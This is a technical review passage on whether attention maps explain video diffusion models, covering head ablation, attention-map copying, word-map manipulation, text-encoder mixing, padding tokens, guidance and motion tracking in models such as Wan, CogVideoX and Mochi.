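Removing a head takes away both its attention weights and its value vectors. In *Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the violation test, changed only the weights. They worked mainly with AnimateDiff, on both its spatial self-attention (within a frame) and its temporal self-attention (between frames). In one layer at a time, they replaced every attention map with either an identity matrix, which gives each token only its own value vector, or a uniform matrix, which gives every token the average of all value vectors.

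Suppose the value vectors at one position in three frames are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The identity matrix leaves them unchanged. The uniform matrix replaces each with their average, 2, so this layer gives all three frames the same update. Uniform temporal attention should therefore reduce movement, while the identity matrix should increase movement but reduce agreement between frames. Liu and colleagues found both effects, using 93 prompts and one random seed.

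These results are good evidence that the weights between frames help control how much the picture moves. They are not direct evidence about word maps, which come from cross-attention, because Liu and colleagues did not change those layers.

Putting an identity matrix in the last spatial layer also sharply reduced consistency between frames, even though that layer never connects one frame with another. Changing temporal attention made individual frames look worse. Knowing which tokens a layer connects is therefore not enough to predict what it will affect in the finished clip.

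Many of the maps that mattered to the video would look featureless on a screen. Most spatial maps were close to uniform, and they appear almost black when drawn without extra contrast. More than 70 percent of the temporal maps had nearly the highest possible entropy. In the first and last spatial layers, replacing the maps with a uniform matrix changed the structure of the frames very little, but replacing them with an identity matrix changed it a lot. This is probably because the maps were already nearly uniform, so these layers were mostly averaging.

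The same explanation makes it hard to rank the layers by importance. A uniform matrix changes a concentrated map much more than a nearly uniform one, so the damage depends partly on the choice of replacement. Liu and colleagues also give inconsistent accounts of the middle of the U-Net. They first report that the identity matrix had little effect there and the uniform matrix had more, but later argue that the identity matrix changes the layout in those layers. The first account fits better with their view that the more concentrated middle maps contain the layout, because a uniform matrix would erase that layout.

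In CogVideoX-5B, replacing the maps in the early layers strongly affected structure, appearance and consistency, while replacing those in the deep layers had almost no effect. Because CogVideoX uses joint attention, replacing a layer's full map with an identity matrix would also stop video tokens from receiving information from the prompt in that layer. The reported results don't separate the effect of losing the prompt from the effect of losing attention among video tokens. The deep-layer result also doesn't prove that the model could do without all of those maps at once. In AnimateDiff, Liu and colleagues found that changing several layers at once often altered the video significantly.

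### Copying a map from another video

An identity matrix is unlike anything the model would normally compute. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by taking self-attention maps from one Wan clip and using them in another. In the web version of their analysis, the two prompts are "A car is driving on the highway" and "A dog is running on the grass". With the car clip's maps, the dog prompt produced a video that closely resembled the original car scene.

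They copied only the weights among video tokens. The cross-attention layers still received the dog prompt, and the value vectors came from the new run. Attention among patches determines which parts of the scene exchange information, and the result suggests that this pattern can largely override the prompt. Similarly, Hertz and colleagues could not turn a bicycle into a car while they kept the bicycle's cross-attention weights, but the maps copied here involve no words.

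Wen and colleagues don't report what the word map for "dog" looked like during the transfer. If it was strongest over the car, it would reflect a layout that came from self-attention. If it still outlined a dog, it would be a poor guide to the finished video, which had no dog in it. If it was faint or scattered, a viewer might at least have been able to tell that the word wasn't having its usual effect.

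When the prompts were more similar, the copied maps could be used to edit a video. Asking for a red car instead of a car normally changed the camera view and the movement as well, even with the same seed. With the maps from the first clip, the new video was nearly identical except that the car was red. Changing the season to winter also worked, but turning the car into a truck gave a poorer result. In these examples, copying the self-attention maps preserved the layout, while the prompt could still change the colour and the season.

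Copying the maps of a single layer usually had much less effect. With the maps from layer 0 or layer 19, the result stayed close to what the new prompt would have produced without them. The maps from layer 3, however, brought the clip close to the source video. Wen and colleagues think this layer may control structural features such as the camera angle. Each of these findings rests on one or a few example videos, so they show that such transfers can happen but not how often.

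### Faint weights and bright weights

The darkest parts of an attention map, where the weights are smallest, can still matter to the result. Wen and colleagues tested this in Mochi on a time-lapse of a blooming flower. At every step they ran the model once to find the smallest weights in each head, and then again with those weights masked. Masking just the lowest 10 percent made the video visibly worse and partly pixelated. Because these weights are the smallest, they make up at most a tenth of the head's total, and far less in a map with a few bright areas.

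Most of the damage came from two of the 48 layers. When Wen and colleagues masked the lowest 20 percent of the weights in one layer at a time, layers 44 and 45 did not tolerate the loss, but nearly all the others did. When they left those two layers intact, they could mask 70 percent of the weights in all the others and still get a reasonably good video. They looked at the maps of the two sensitive layers to see what set them apart, but the maps closely resembled those of the other layers.

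A person who inspected only the maps could not have predicted this. Wen and colleagues don't identify the cause. The faint weights may multiply long value vectors, or the layers may come so late that the network has little chance to correct an error. The sensitivity isn't inevitable, because after they retrained the last four layers of a Mochi variant from scratch, masking 20 percent no longer affected the quality.

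They also changed how concentrated the weights in layer 44 are by dividing the attention scores by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.2, which concentrates the weights much more, produced very different videos that usually still looked good and were occasionally better than the originals. This only partly fits the critics' argument from alternative weights, because the videos changed along with the weights.

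Bright patterns in an attention map can be just as misleading. In some of Mochi's heads, most video tokens give a large part of their attention to the same token, called an attention sink, which appears as a bright vertical line in the matrix. Wen and colleagues switched off all such heads, about 4 percent of the total, and the flower video kept its quality. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made it worse.

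The short value vectors of the sink tokens probably explain this. But the difference from random heads could also come from layer position, because the sink heads are all in the last four layers, mostly in the last two, while the random heads could come from anywhere in the network. Choosing the random heads from the same layers would have tested this. Wen and colleagues found sinks consistently in Mochi and occasionally in HunyuanVideo, but not in Wan or CogVideoX.

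Whether a head or token is dispensable depends on the measure used. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) ran the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on 553 prompts and, at each step, blocked the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. An automatic score of how well the picture matched the prompt changed by only −0.0005, within the 0.002 margin they treated as negligible. Scores from models that predict human preferences did not change significantly either.

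Yet the pictures changed noticeably, while still matching the prompts equally well. On 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked either the most-attended token or a random one in all heads of that layer. LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images, was 0.347 for the most-attended token and 0.053 for a random one. With ten or more tokens blocked, choosing the most-attended ones also lowered the predicted preference scores more than choosing random ones.

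Nearly all of the most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 were prompt tokens, though Wu and Summa did not identify which words or special tokens. The sinks in Mochi were video tokens. So the brightest word map may belong to a token that isn't needed for the picture to match the prompt but still affects which picture comes out. One flower video that "preserves quality" isn't enough to show whether the same is true of Mochi's sinks.

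### Moving the word maps

*AttentionBender*, the tool described earlier, intervenes on word maps directly. Cole and Grierson used five prompts, which featured a rose, a galloping horse, a ship, an actor walking towards the camera, and a kiss. Each clip was only 25 frames long and was generated in 10 denoising steps.

| Change to the maps of all words | What the picture did |
|---|---|
| Shift sideways or up and down | The scene moved in the same direction, but subjects smeared or broke apart |
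| Enlarge by 4 percent | In the ship clip, the subject grew slightly and stayed intact |
| Enlarge much more | The subject became distorted instead of simply larger |
| Rotate | The scene fell apart more as the angle grew, and a round flower survived better than other subjects |
| Flip left to right | The layout was roughly mirrored, with heavy distortion |
| Flip upside down | Sky stayed above ground, and parts of the horse appeared in the wrong places |

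Shifting every word's map by the same amount gives each video token the mixture of words computed for a token some distance away. The scene tends to move with the maps, but their influence is limited. When the maps were flipped upside down, the top of the frame received the mixture meant for the ground, yet the model still drew the sky there. Cole and Grierson suggest that the weights provide a rough spatial distribution, while the value vectors and the feed-forward layers make a horse or a landscape look the way it normally does. Self-attention could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

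Some of the distortion may come from the method. The model computes new weights at every step from a latent that the previous shift has already affected. If the horse has begun to move right, its new map will also lie further right, and the tool then shifts that map again. Over 10 steps, the target position would keep moving right. A fairer test of whether the horse follows its map would be to save the original clip's maps in advance and apply a single shift relative to those.

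Cole and Grierson also describe the experiment inconsistently. In the main text, they report that they rescaled the changed weights to add up to 1 and used a guidance scale of 6.5, but the settings in their appendix have rescaling turned off and a guidance scale of 4.5. Rescaling makes no difference to shifts, flips and rotations of all words together, because each token receives a complete set of weights, or an average of several sets, that already adds up to 1. But it would cancel the change when the tool multiplies all weights by the same factor. Cole and Grierson saw stronger textures at factors above 1, so rescaling was probably off in at least those runs. Rescaling would also matter for changes to one word, which alter the total weight at each token.

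Distorting the map of a single word usually changed little, but *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) shows a clear exception. Using a faster system based on Wan and the prompt "a purple tulip flower", they varied the weights for "purple tulip" between 0 and 1 times their normal value. The flower's colour changed while the composition stayed the same.

The two results are compatible because reducing a word's weights is a different test from moving them. Reducing the weights limits how much of the word's content reaches the video, whereas moving them can still deliver the content, but to other places. The tulip example also changes two of the four words at once, and the remaining word "flower" can keep a flower in the picture. It is one demonstration, and Cole and colleagues have not yet evaluated the tool systematically, but it shows that the weights for one or two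 words can control a visible property.

The tool also had more effect when it changed only layers 13 to 18 than when it changed only the first six or the last six, although changing every layer had the most effect. This is consistent with the importance of layers 0 and 1 in the basketball experiment if the heads in those two layers add much the same information everywhere. Moving their maps would then change little, while removing the heads would take that information away.

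### What each intervention allows one to conclude

The interventions answer different questions, even when they involve the same head.

| Intervention | What a change in the video supports | Why no change is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a head | The model used something the head provided | Other heads may have compensated |
| Replacing a head's output with its average | Differences between places or frames in that output matter | The head may matter by adding the same thing everywhere |
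| Replacing its weights with a fixed matrix | The pattern of weights matters in that layer | The original weights may have been similar to the replacement |
| Copying weights from another clip | The weights carry whatever features come with them | The two clips may have had similar weights to begin with |
| Moving a word's weights | The location of those weights affects the picture | The text encoder may have spread the word's content to other positions |
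| Turning a word's weights down | The word's content, or the weight freed for other words, affects the picture | Other words may provide the same content |

None of these interventions directly tests the averaged heatmap that most people look at, because the network has no corresponding component to switch off. Cole and Grierson came closest by shifting the maps in all heads at once, which also shifts the average.

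Even the basketball experiment tested whole heads rather than the word "basketball". Each cross-attention head combines value vectors from the whole prompt, so switching it off also removes what it received from "falls", "bounces" and "floor". The experiment establishes that certain heads are needed for the ball's path in the clips shown and that their maps for "basketball" lie on that path, but it doesn't yet establish that the attention weights on that word put the ball there.

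Combining the two methods would test that more directly. A researcher could shift the weights for "basketball" only in the heads with a clear path and a high contribution, and only during the first few steps, when the path takes shape. As a control, the researcher could make the same shift in heads with an equally clear path but a low contribution. If the ball moved with the first shift but not the second, the map from the first group of heads would have predicted something that the average map and the finished video could not.

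## Whether a word's effect appears in that word's map

Shifting the weights for "basketball" would move whatever the vector in that position contains, which could be more than a basketball. Some of the word's effect could also reach the video through other positions. A word map covers only one position, so a word's map can stay dark even when the word shapes the frames as the user intended.

### Mixing in the text encoder

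Take the prompt "a red car on a wet road". The text encoder starts with a vector for each word that doesn't depend on the neighbouring words, and its self-attention layers then add information from the rest of the prompt. Suppose each vector has just two entries, one for "car" and one for "red", so the two words start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one layer, the position of "car" gives 70 percent of its weight to itself and 30 percent to "red". If the value vectors are simply the words' own vectors, the new vector for "car" is

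(1, 0) + 0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (1.7, 0.3)

A video token that attends only to "car" now also receives some information about "red", so the car could come out red even if no video token gave any weight to "red".

These numbers are invented, and real encoders may mix less. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured the mixing in image generators, mainly FLUX-schnell, whose T5 encoder belongs to the same family as Wan's. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one word or fixed expression, and replaced all the others with vectors from empty padding tokens. A vision-language model then checked the resulting images for anything else the prompt had mentioned. They did not count things that also appeared when the word was encoded alone. Of 15,950 pairs of items, only 10.65 percent showed any transfer. For example, the image made from the vector for "dog"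 in "a green dog" showed no green.

This evidence suggests that "car" would probably not make the car red by itself. But the test detects only information strong enough to have a visible effect when a vector acts alone. A vector like (1.7, 0.3) might produce cars of every colour on its own and still make the car redder when "red" is present. The 11 percent figure is also rough, because the vision-language model agreed with human annotators on 81 percent of the cases they checked for this experiment.

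When transfer happens, it can change what the model draws. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table. A map for "pool" would probably cover that table and look correct. The word "table" caused the mistake, but its influence came through the vector for "pool", so the map for "table" couldn't show it.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image generators from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle", using the same design with different text encoders. One encoder gave each word a fixed random vector plus a marker for its position, so no word's vector held information about the other words. In that model, cutting one head's attention to the relation words lowered the share of correct arrangements from 67 to 33 percent. With T5 as the encoder, masking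 the relation words had little effect, but masking the name of the second shape cut the accuracy of the arrangement by 50 percent.

Wang and colleagues then edited only the vector for that shape, subtracting the component they had estimated for "lower left" and adding three times the component for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly, while their shapes and colours stayed the same. The two models place objects about equally well, but the map for "above" would be a sensible place to look for the word's effect in only one of them.

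Even a word with no content can affect the output by changing the vectors of nearby words. Adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 model's accuracy on arrangements from 81 to 50 percent, while the accuracy of the model with random vectors rose from 84 to 86 percent. The extra word had probably altered the vector for the shape's name, which the model uses to determine the arrangement, and a map for "the" would not show this.

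Masking the colour words had little effect in the T5 model either. This seems directly relevant to the red car, but the data had only two colours and the two objects never shared one, so the remaining colour word identified the masked one. Large pretrained models may also fall between the two small ones. In PixArt-Sigma, Wang and colleagues found spatial information in both the relation word and the object words, though the model had real success with only 8 of 30 object pairs.

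For video models, there is little beyond an assumption that a word's vector takes in context from the rest of the caption. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *InstanceV*, extended Wan with a separate phrase for each object. They reasoned that a phrase encoded alone lacks this context, so they added a module to supply it. They did not measure how much context each word's vector normally contains.

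A word can also span several tokens. FLUX's encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. Among words and expressions with two or more tokens, Kaplan and colleagues found that 52 percent of the tokens did not produce the item on their own. If an image had matched its prompt, replacing those tokens with padding almost never changed that. Someone who looked only at the map for "pe" could wrongly conclude that the word had no effect.

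### A first token that may stand for the whole prompt

Wen and colleagues report a more extreme concentration in two video models, Mochi and HunyuanVideo. In both, most of the attention to text goes to the first token, which marks the start of the prompt, even when the prompt is long. When Wen and colleagues removed the vectors of all later tokens from Mochi, it generated a very similar video. They conclude that only the first text token matters, but they show this only in Mochi and for a single prompt, a time-lapse of a flower blooming in a meadow at sunrise.

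Their explanation is that the text encoder lets every token gather information from every other, so the first one may contain a summary of the prompt. That doesn't fit HunyuanVideo's main encoder. *HunyuanVideo* describes it as a language model with causal attention, in which a token can use only the tokens before it, so the first token can't contain a summary of the later words when it leaves the encoder. However, the model also has a small "token refiner" that works in both directions and could add such a summary to the first token before the video model uses it. Joint attention could do the same later.

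Without a removal test on HunyuanVideo, the first token's large weight could also mean that the token is an attention sink with little content. The test would also have to remove the CLIP summary vector, because it bypasses the attention layers. Wen and colleagues don't say whether Mochi had any other access to the full prompt during their test.

A useful control would replace the first token's vector with one from another prompt, such as "a train in the snow", and start from the same noise. If Mochi then drew a train, that would show that the first token carries the content. It would also help to try prompts that are harder to summarise than a flower in a meadow, such as one asking for three blue cups to the left of a red one. Wen and colleagues warn that relying on the first token may limit fine control.

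Kaplan and colleagues found something similar in one image generator, SDXL-Turbo, whose CLIP encoder concentrates most of the meaning in one special token and leaves little in the word tokens. In a model like that, the map for "flower" could be faint even though a flower fills the frame. The special token's map would be bright, but a reader couldn't use it to tell the effect of "flower" from that of "meadow".

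### Padding tokens

Wan's encoder output has 512 positions, and the prompt "a red car on a wet road" fills fewer than a dozen. Models usually fill the rest with padding tokens, which don't represent any word. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests whether six image generators use these tokens.

| Image generator | Text encoder trained for image generation | How the text enters | Use of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
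| Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL | No | Cross-attention | None found |
| LDM, LLaMA-UNet | Yes | Cross-attention | The text encoder stores prompt content there |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX | No | Joint attention | The image model writes information there during denoising |

The researchers wrote 500 prompts and generated ten images from each. In one test, they replaced either the words' vectors or the padding's vectors with "clean" padding, encoded without any prompt. They then measured the distance between the resulting set of images and the set made with the full prompt. For LLaMA-UNet, the distance was 7.37 when they kept only the words' vectors and 0.48 when they kept only the padding's, so the padding preserved the images better. For FLUX the result was the reverse, with 0.01 for the words and 14.52 for the padding.

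That test can't detect information that reaches the padding later. The researchers therefore repeated the replacement before every attention block and at every denoising step. The images FLUX made from the words alone now had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals. Those made from the padding alone had a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for clean padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy style but not the requested scene.

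In FLUX, many padding tokens also had bright maps over the main objects, whereas in Stable Diffusion XL only the words and the end-of-text marker did. Part of the effect of "cozy" in FLUX may therefore appear in the padding tokens' maps, which a user might not think to check. But a clear padding map isn't proof that the token carries part of the prompt. In *Seg4Diff* (2025), individual padding tokens still highlighted distinct regions of the picture when an image diffusion transformer ran on an empty prompt.

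No equivalent test on a video model seems to have been published. If the pattern carries over, Wan would make little use of its padding as long as its text encoder stayed fixed during training, while CogVideoX, Mochi and HunyuanVideo could store information in theirs. How a model uses its padding would also depend on whether it masks it. Unmasked padding takes a share of the attention even if it has no content, which makes the words' maps fainter.

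### Prompt tokens that change from layer to layer

Joint attention also updates the prompt tokens, so the map for "car" in a late layer belongs to a vector that dozens of earlier layers may have altered. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) measured how much of the original information survives in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. For each layer, it trained a small classifier to recognise from a token's vector whether the token was a noun, an adjective, a numeral, a spatial relation or something else. Accuracy fell steadily with depth, and most sharply for spatial relations.

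They suggest this happens because training compares only the image with its target, so the network isn't directly trained to preserve the text vectors after the necessary information has passed from them to the image.

Recognising a word's type is a crude test of whether its meaning survives. The researchers got better evidence by adding a small amount of the early text vectors to the later layers, without retraining the models. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5's overall score rose from 0.718 to 0.764, and its score for positions rose from 0.26 to 0.32. These gains suggest that the late vectors had lost some useful information.

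While the prompt tokens lose information about the words, they can gain information about the picture, as Helbling and colleagues' concept tokens did. The map for a late "car" token could trace the car accurately because the token has come to resemble that part of the video.

The share of attention given to text can also change between layers. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a video model that, like HunyuanVideo, has some layers with separate parameters for text and video and others that share them. Text receives substantially less attention in the shared layers, so the developers added a separate cross-attention step there to keep text from competing with the video tokens. In models without such a step, a plain average over layers would mostly reflect the maps from the separate layers, regardless of the prompt's effect in the shared ones.

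### Guidance and the missing comparison

*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that both CogVideoX and Wan use guidance. Guidance amplifies the difference between two passes, but a word's map comes from only one of them.

Suppose the red car is already visible in the latent, but the road isn't wet yet. The invented numbers below describe one entry of the predicted direction at two places, with a guidance scale of 5.

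| Place | Weight for "car" | Prediction with prompt | Prediction without prompt | Difference | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the car | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| On the road | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The attention map for "car" is bright on the car, but the prompt has little effect there because the network would have continued the car even without the prompt. After guidance, the prompt shifts the prediction by 0.10 on the car and by 1.00 on the road, so the bright area of the map is not where the prompt has the most effect.

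The difference in the table comes from the whole prompt. To isolate "car", one would compare the guided prediction for the full prompt with the guided prediction for a prompt without the word. If v stands for the network's prediction on the same latent, then

guided(full) − guided(without "car") = s · [v(full) − v(without "car")]

The pass without any prompt is the same whether or not the prompt contains the word, so it cancels out when the two cases are compared. Within a single step, guidance therefore multiplies the word's effect by the same number everywhere and doesn't move it. The map includes no comparison with a pass without the word. This matters more with guidance, which can turn a small difference into a large change in the clip.

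Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by scoring heads against the difference between the passes, but their score doesn't isolate what "basketball" contributes.

### Why Wan's maps can still look right

Wan is the most favourable case for word maps. Its prompt vectors don't absorb video content from layer to layer, and Cole and Grierson found that its maps fall on the named objects. The maps for "cat" and "Eiffel Tower" would hardly have separated if the text encoder had mixed the prompt thoroughly, so the position of a noun in Wan evidently remains tied to that noun. This fits the low rate of transfer that Kaplan and colleagues found in FLUX.

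This is a good argument against treating the positions as interchangeable, but it is less helpful for adjectives and relations. The maps for "red" and "car" would probably both lie on the car whether the colour came from one word's vector, the other's or both, so their location doesn't show where the colour came from.

### Removing and swapping tokens

A researcher can find out by removing "red" in two ways and generating each clip from the same noise. Deleting the word before encoding allows every vector in the prompt to change. Replacing only its vector after encoding leaves the others as they were, including any redness they have picked up. For one denoising step, this gives

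total effect = v(full prompt) − v(prompt without "red")

effect through its own position = v(full prompt) − v(full prompt with the vector for "red" replaced by padding)

The map for "red" can explain at most the second quantity. If the second is much smaller than the first, most of the word's effect reaches the video through other positions. Replacing the vector matters because deleting it would make the softmax divide its share of attention among the remaining tokens.

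Swaps can then show where the colour is stored:

| Change after encoding "a red car on a wet road" | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vector for "red" with padding | The car stays red | Another position also carries the colour |
| Use the vector for "car" from "a blue car on a wet road" | The car turns blue or purple | The vector for "car" carries colour |
| Keep only "car" and replace the rest with padding | Red cars appear more often than with the prompt "car" | The vector for "car" carries enough red to act alone |
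| Use the vector for "car" from "a red car on a dry road" | The road becomes drier | The vector for "car" carries information about the road |

Even a harmless swap of vectors may change the video, so each test needs several seeds and a control. The control could use the vector for "car" from "a red car on a damp road", which should leave the colour alone and would show how much the video changes just because a vector came from another prompt. In a joint-attention model, the researcher would have to repeat the replacement before every layer, as in *Padding Tone*, because neighbouring tokens could otherwise pass the missing information back.

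Kaplan and colleagues showed that replacing a word's vector can locate the cause of an image generator's errors. They collected 110 prompts in which one word led the model to misread another, ambiguous word. For example, "bats fly around a baseball stadium" produced baseball bats. When they replaced the ambiguous word's vector with one encoded without the misleading context, FLUX-schnell's error rate fell from 94 to 14 percent. They changed nothing in the image model, so most of these errors must have come from the text encoder's output.

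Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson came closest to testing this in Wan when they turned down "purple" and "tulip" together, and a purple tulip lost its colour. A small change to that experiment would be to turn down only "purple". If the flower stayed purple, the map for "purple" would be missing at least part of what produces the colour.

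## Whether attention maps explain motion

Reducing attention to a colour word changes how each frame looks. A verb such as "bounces" must also affect how frames differ from one another, because the ball is in the air, then on the floor, then in the air again. A map for "bounces" can show which video tokens attend to the verb, but in Wan only self-attention can make the ball's path consistent across frames, and self-attention involves no prompt tokens.

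The verb's own vector still matters for some motions. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* tests this in Wan by replacing the verb's vector with zeros in all 30 layers, using prompts such as "A person kicks another person". An automatic score for the presence of the motion fell by 1.53 for "push", 1.07 for "bite" and 0.72 for "kick". It fell less for "headbutt" and "slap", and rose by 0.10 for "punch". Other positions in the prompt may carry the meaning of "punch", or the original clips may have shown little punching. In either case, a map for "punch" would explain little about why anyone in the clip moves.

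The same work also changed the position encoding, a signal in self-attention that marks each video token's row, column and frame. When all frames received the same time position, the clips became nearly static, and even the camera stopped moving. All motion in Wan's clips seems to depend on this signal, which doesn't appear in any word map.

### Following points from frame to frame

Nam and colleagues developed DiffTrack to study how frames exchange information about movement. It checks whether attention links the same physical point in different frames. They generated clips with CogVideoX-2B and had people pick the 100 with the best motion and picture quality, 50 of moving subjects and 50 of still scenes with a moving camera. A separate tracking program, CoTracker, then followed points through each clip. Because people picked the best clips, the results describe how the model behaves when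 it generates motion well.

DiffTrack takes the query of a point in the first frame, say a fox's ear, and compares it with the keys of all patches in a later frame. The patch with the highest score counts as the match. Nam and colleagues then calculate three measures for every layer and denoising step:

- Matching accuracy is the share of matches that lie close to CoTracker's path.
- Confidence is the largest attention weight that the point gives to any single patch in the later frame.
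- The attention score is the total weight that the point gives to all other frames, as opposed to its own frame and the prompt.

None of these is enough alone. In some layers, the ear attends very confidently to one patch in each later frame, but always at the same place on the screen. If the fox has walked on, that patch may now contain grass. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the position encoding. In other layers, the matches are correct and confident, but about half of the weight goes to the prompt, compared with less than a fifth in most layers. This leaves little weight for other frames, so the correct matches have less influence on the video.

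They therefore normalise the measures and combine them in a harmonic mean, which is low if any measure is low. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The 20 best combinations of layer and step all came from one of the 30 layers, and the best 50 came from a handful of layers.

Queries and keys gave more accurate matches than the features after each attention layer, but for outlining objects, attention outputs worked better than raw weights. Both results make sense if the features mostly describe appearance. Two patches of red fur look alike, which helps to outline the fox but makes it harder to tell its ear from its tail.

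Nam and colleagues also used the best layer to track points in real videos. The scores below are the percentage of points tracked correctly, averaged over error limits from 1 to 16 pixels.

| Source of the features | Kinetics, 1,189 videos | DAVIS, 30 videos |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.2 | 46.9 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| HunyuanVideo | 45.5 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator | 42.9 | 39.7 |
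| DINOv2, an image recognition model | 38.4 | 42.1 |

The video models score highest, but only after a change in how the frames are encoded. With the usual compression of four frames into one, CogVideoX-2B scored only 26.9 on DAVIS. It reached 46.3 after Nam and colleagues encoded every frame separately and repeated the first frame in each batch. Normal generation keeps the compression, so neither a self-attention map nor a word map can show movement within a group of four frames.

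The tracking also used the last denoising step, when the video is almost finished. It shows that the model can follow motion in a nearly clean video, but not how that motion arose.

A second experiment intervened during generation. At each step, Nam and colleagues ran the model a second time with the attention between frames set to zero in three of the best-matching layers, and pushed the result away from that damaged prediction:

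guided = normal prediction + s · (normal prediction − damaged prediction)

In paired comparisons, people preferred the motion in the guided clips 85 percent of the time for CogVideoX-2B and 59 percent for CogVideoX-5B. But they also thought the guided clips matched the prompt better, in 81 and 70 percent of comparisons respectively. For the larger model, the preference was stronger for prompt matching than for motion, so the method may improve the clips in general.

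A control with the three worst-matching layers of CogVideoX-5B supports part of the claim. Guidance with the best-matching layers raised subject consistency from 0.916 to 0.928, while guidance with the worst left it almost unchanged at 0.915. But measured movement rose more with the worst layers (from 0.667 to 0.706) than with the best (to 0.686). The selected layers seem to help keep a moving subject intact, but the experiment provides no evidence that they cause its motion.

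### When the prompt sets the motion

In CogVideoX-2B, video tokens give much of their attention to the prompt and to their own frame during the early steps. Attention to the prompt then drops and stays low, apart from a slight rise near the end, while attention between frames becomes the largest share. Nam and colleagues take this to mean that the text sets the overall layout first and that the frames then coordinate the details.

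This affects any word map that averages over all steps. Suppose the prompt receives half of the attention in the first 10 of 50 steps and a tenth in the other 40. The early steps contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the later ones 40 × 0.1 = 4, so a fifth of the steps provides more than half of the map's brightness. In Wan, the weights on the prompt always add up to 1, so the first 10 steps would provide exactly a fifth. An average map from Wan therefore comes mostly from steps in which the prompt may no longer be changing the motion.

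Two studies suggest that the motion is settled by then. *Diverse Motion Customization via Control-based Dynamic Optimization* (2026) started a clip with one prompt and later switched to another with the same subject but a different motion. Switching after about the first 20 percent of denoising left the motion nearly unchanged. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) used clips in which something moves through a maze and decoded the model's estimate of the finished clip at every step. By step 5, the route agreed with the final one to 93 percent, averaged over 163 mazes. These decoded estimates are the kind of preview proposed earlier as a fair comparison for word maps, and in these mazes they show the path early without any attention map.

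DiffTrack's matches, by contrast, improve through most of the denoising process and decline only slightly at the end. If the path is fixed in the first fifth of the process, the clearest matches come too late to have determined it. They may instead keep the fox's ear attached to the fox while the model fills in the fur. Nam and colleagues point out that early matches are hard to measure because the latent is still so noisy. *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* scores heads only on the first 15 percent of the process. For calibration, the researchers started with 75 scenes and kept the 46 in which the generated object had moved correctly.

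### How a ball gets stuck in the air

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of those early steps in the second half of their basketball study. They investigate how the model places the ball at one position in each frame when the early map for "basketball" has several bright spots.

Li and colleagues call these spots candidate regions. To measure how well two candidates in different frames support each other, they normalise the self-attention in each direction and multiply the two values. A candidate's overall score is the average of its highest support value in each frame. The scores are unstable during the first few steps, and the eventual winner often scores lower than its closest competitor. By step 10, the winners' scores are clearly separated from the others.

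Li and colleagues then examined a failed clip, in which the ball bounces in mid-air and stops there. At step 2, the leading candidate in latent frame 14 was in the lower part of the picture, where a falling ball should be. At step 3, a candidate higher in the picture overtook it, with a score of 0.33 against 0.21. In latent frame 10, the ball had already settled high in the picture, with a score of 0.63. They conclude that frame 10 pulled the ball in frame 14 up to the same height.

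They trace this pull to the position encoding. Wan uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a query and a key have the same content, one such pair contributes to their attention score in proportion to

cos(distance × θ)

where θ is the rotation per patch. With θ = 0.1, the contribution is 1 at the same place and 0.54 at a distance of 10 patches. Other pairs rotate faster or slower, but their average also tends to fall with distance. A region therefore tends to attend to the same place in every other frame. Li and colleagues saw this in most of Wan's self-attention maps and call it spatial anchoring. A few frames that settle early in a bad position can then draw their neighbours to it.

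A word map from the finished clip would not show any of this. The map for "basketball" would cover a ball hanging in the air, and a viewer who only checked whether it covered the ball would consider it a success. The early maps show the rival positions, but not which frames support each one.

The case for this account is still thin because it relies heavily on one failed clip. Li and colleagues write that the other failures they show share the mechanism, but they don't trace those in the same detail. Losing an early lead also doesn't by itself indicate failure. In a clip where the ball fell and bounced properly, the eventual loser in frame 4 led 0.44 to 0.37 at step 3 but trailed 0.34 to 0.62 one step later.

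### Does the repair confirm the explanation?

If anchoring is too strong, weakening it should help. Li and colleagues multiplied the rotation angles for height and width by 0.70 during the first five steps. In the example above, this raises the contribution at a distance of 10 patches from 0.54 to 0.76. They tested the change on VideoPhy, a set of 343 prompts about everyday physical interactions, with one clip per prompt. People who didn't know which version of the model had made each clip judged whether its motion obeyed physical laws.

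| Version of Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | Physically sensible clips, percent |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.5 |
| Weaker anchoring, no retraining | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuning on videos of physical events | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning and weaker anchoring | 42.0 |
| Rewritten prompts | 44.3 |
| Rewritten prompts and weaker anchoring | 58.9 |
| All three | 62.7 |

Changing only the angles raised the number of sensible clips from 101 to 137 and helped in every combination, which is impressive for such a small change. This result is better evidence than the candidate scores alone, because Li and colleagues derived the change from their explanation and it could easily have failed.

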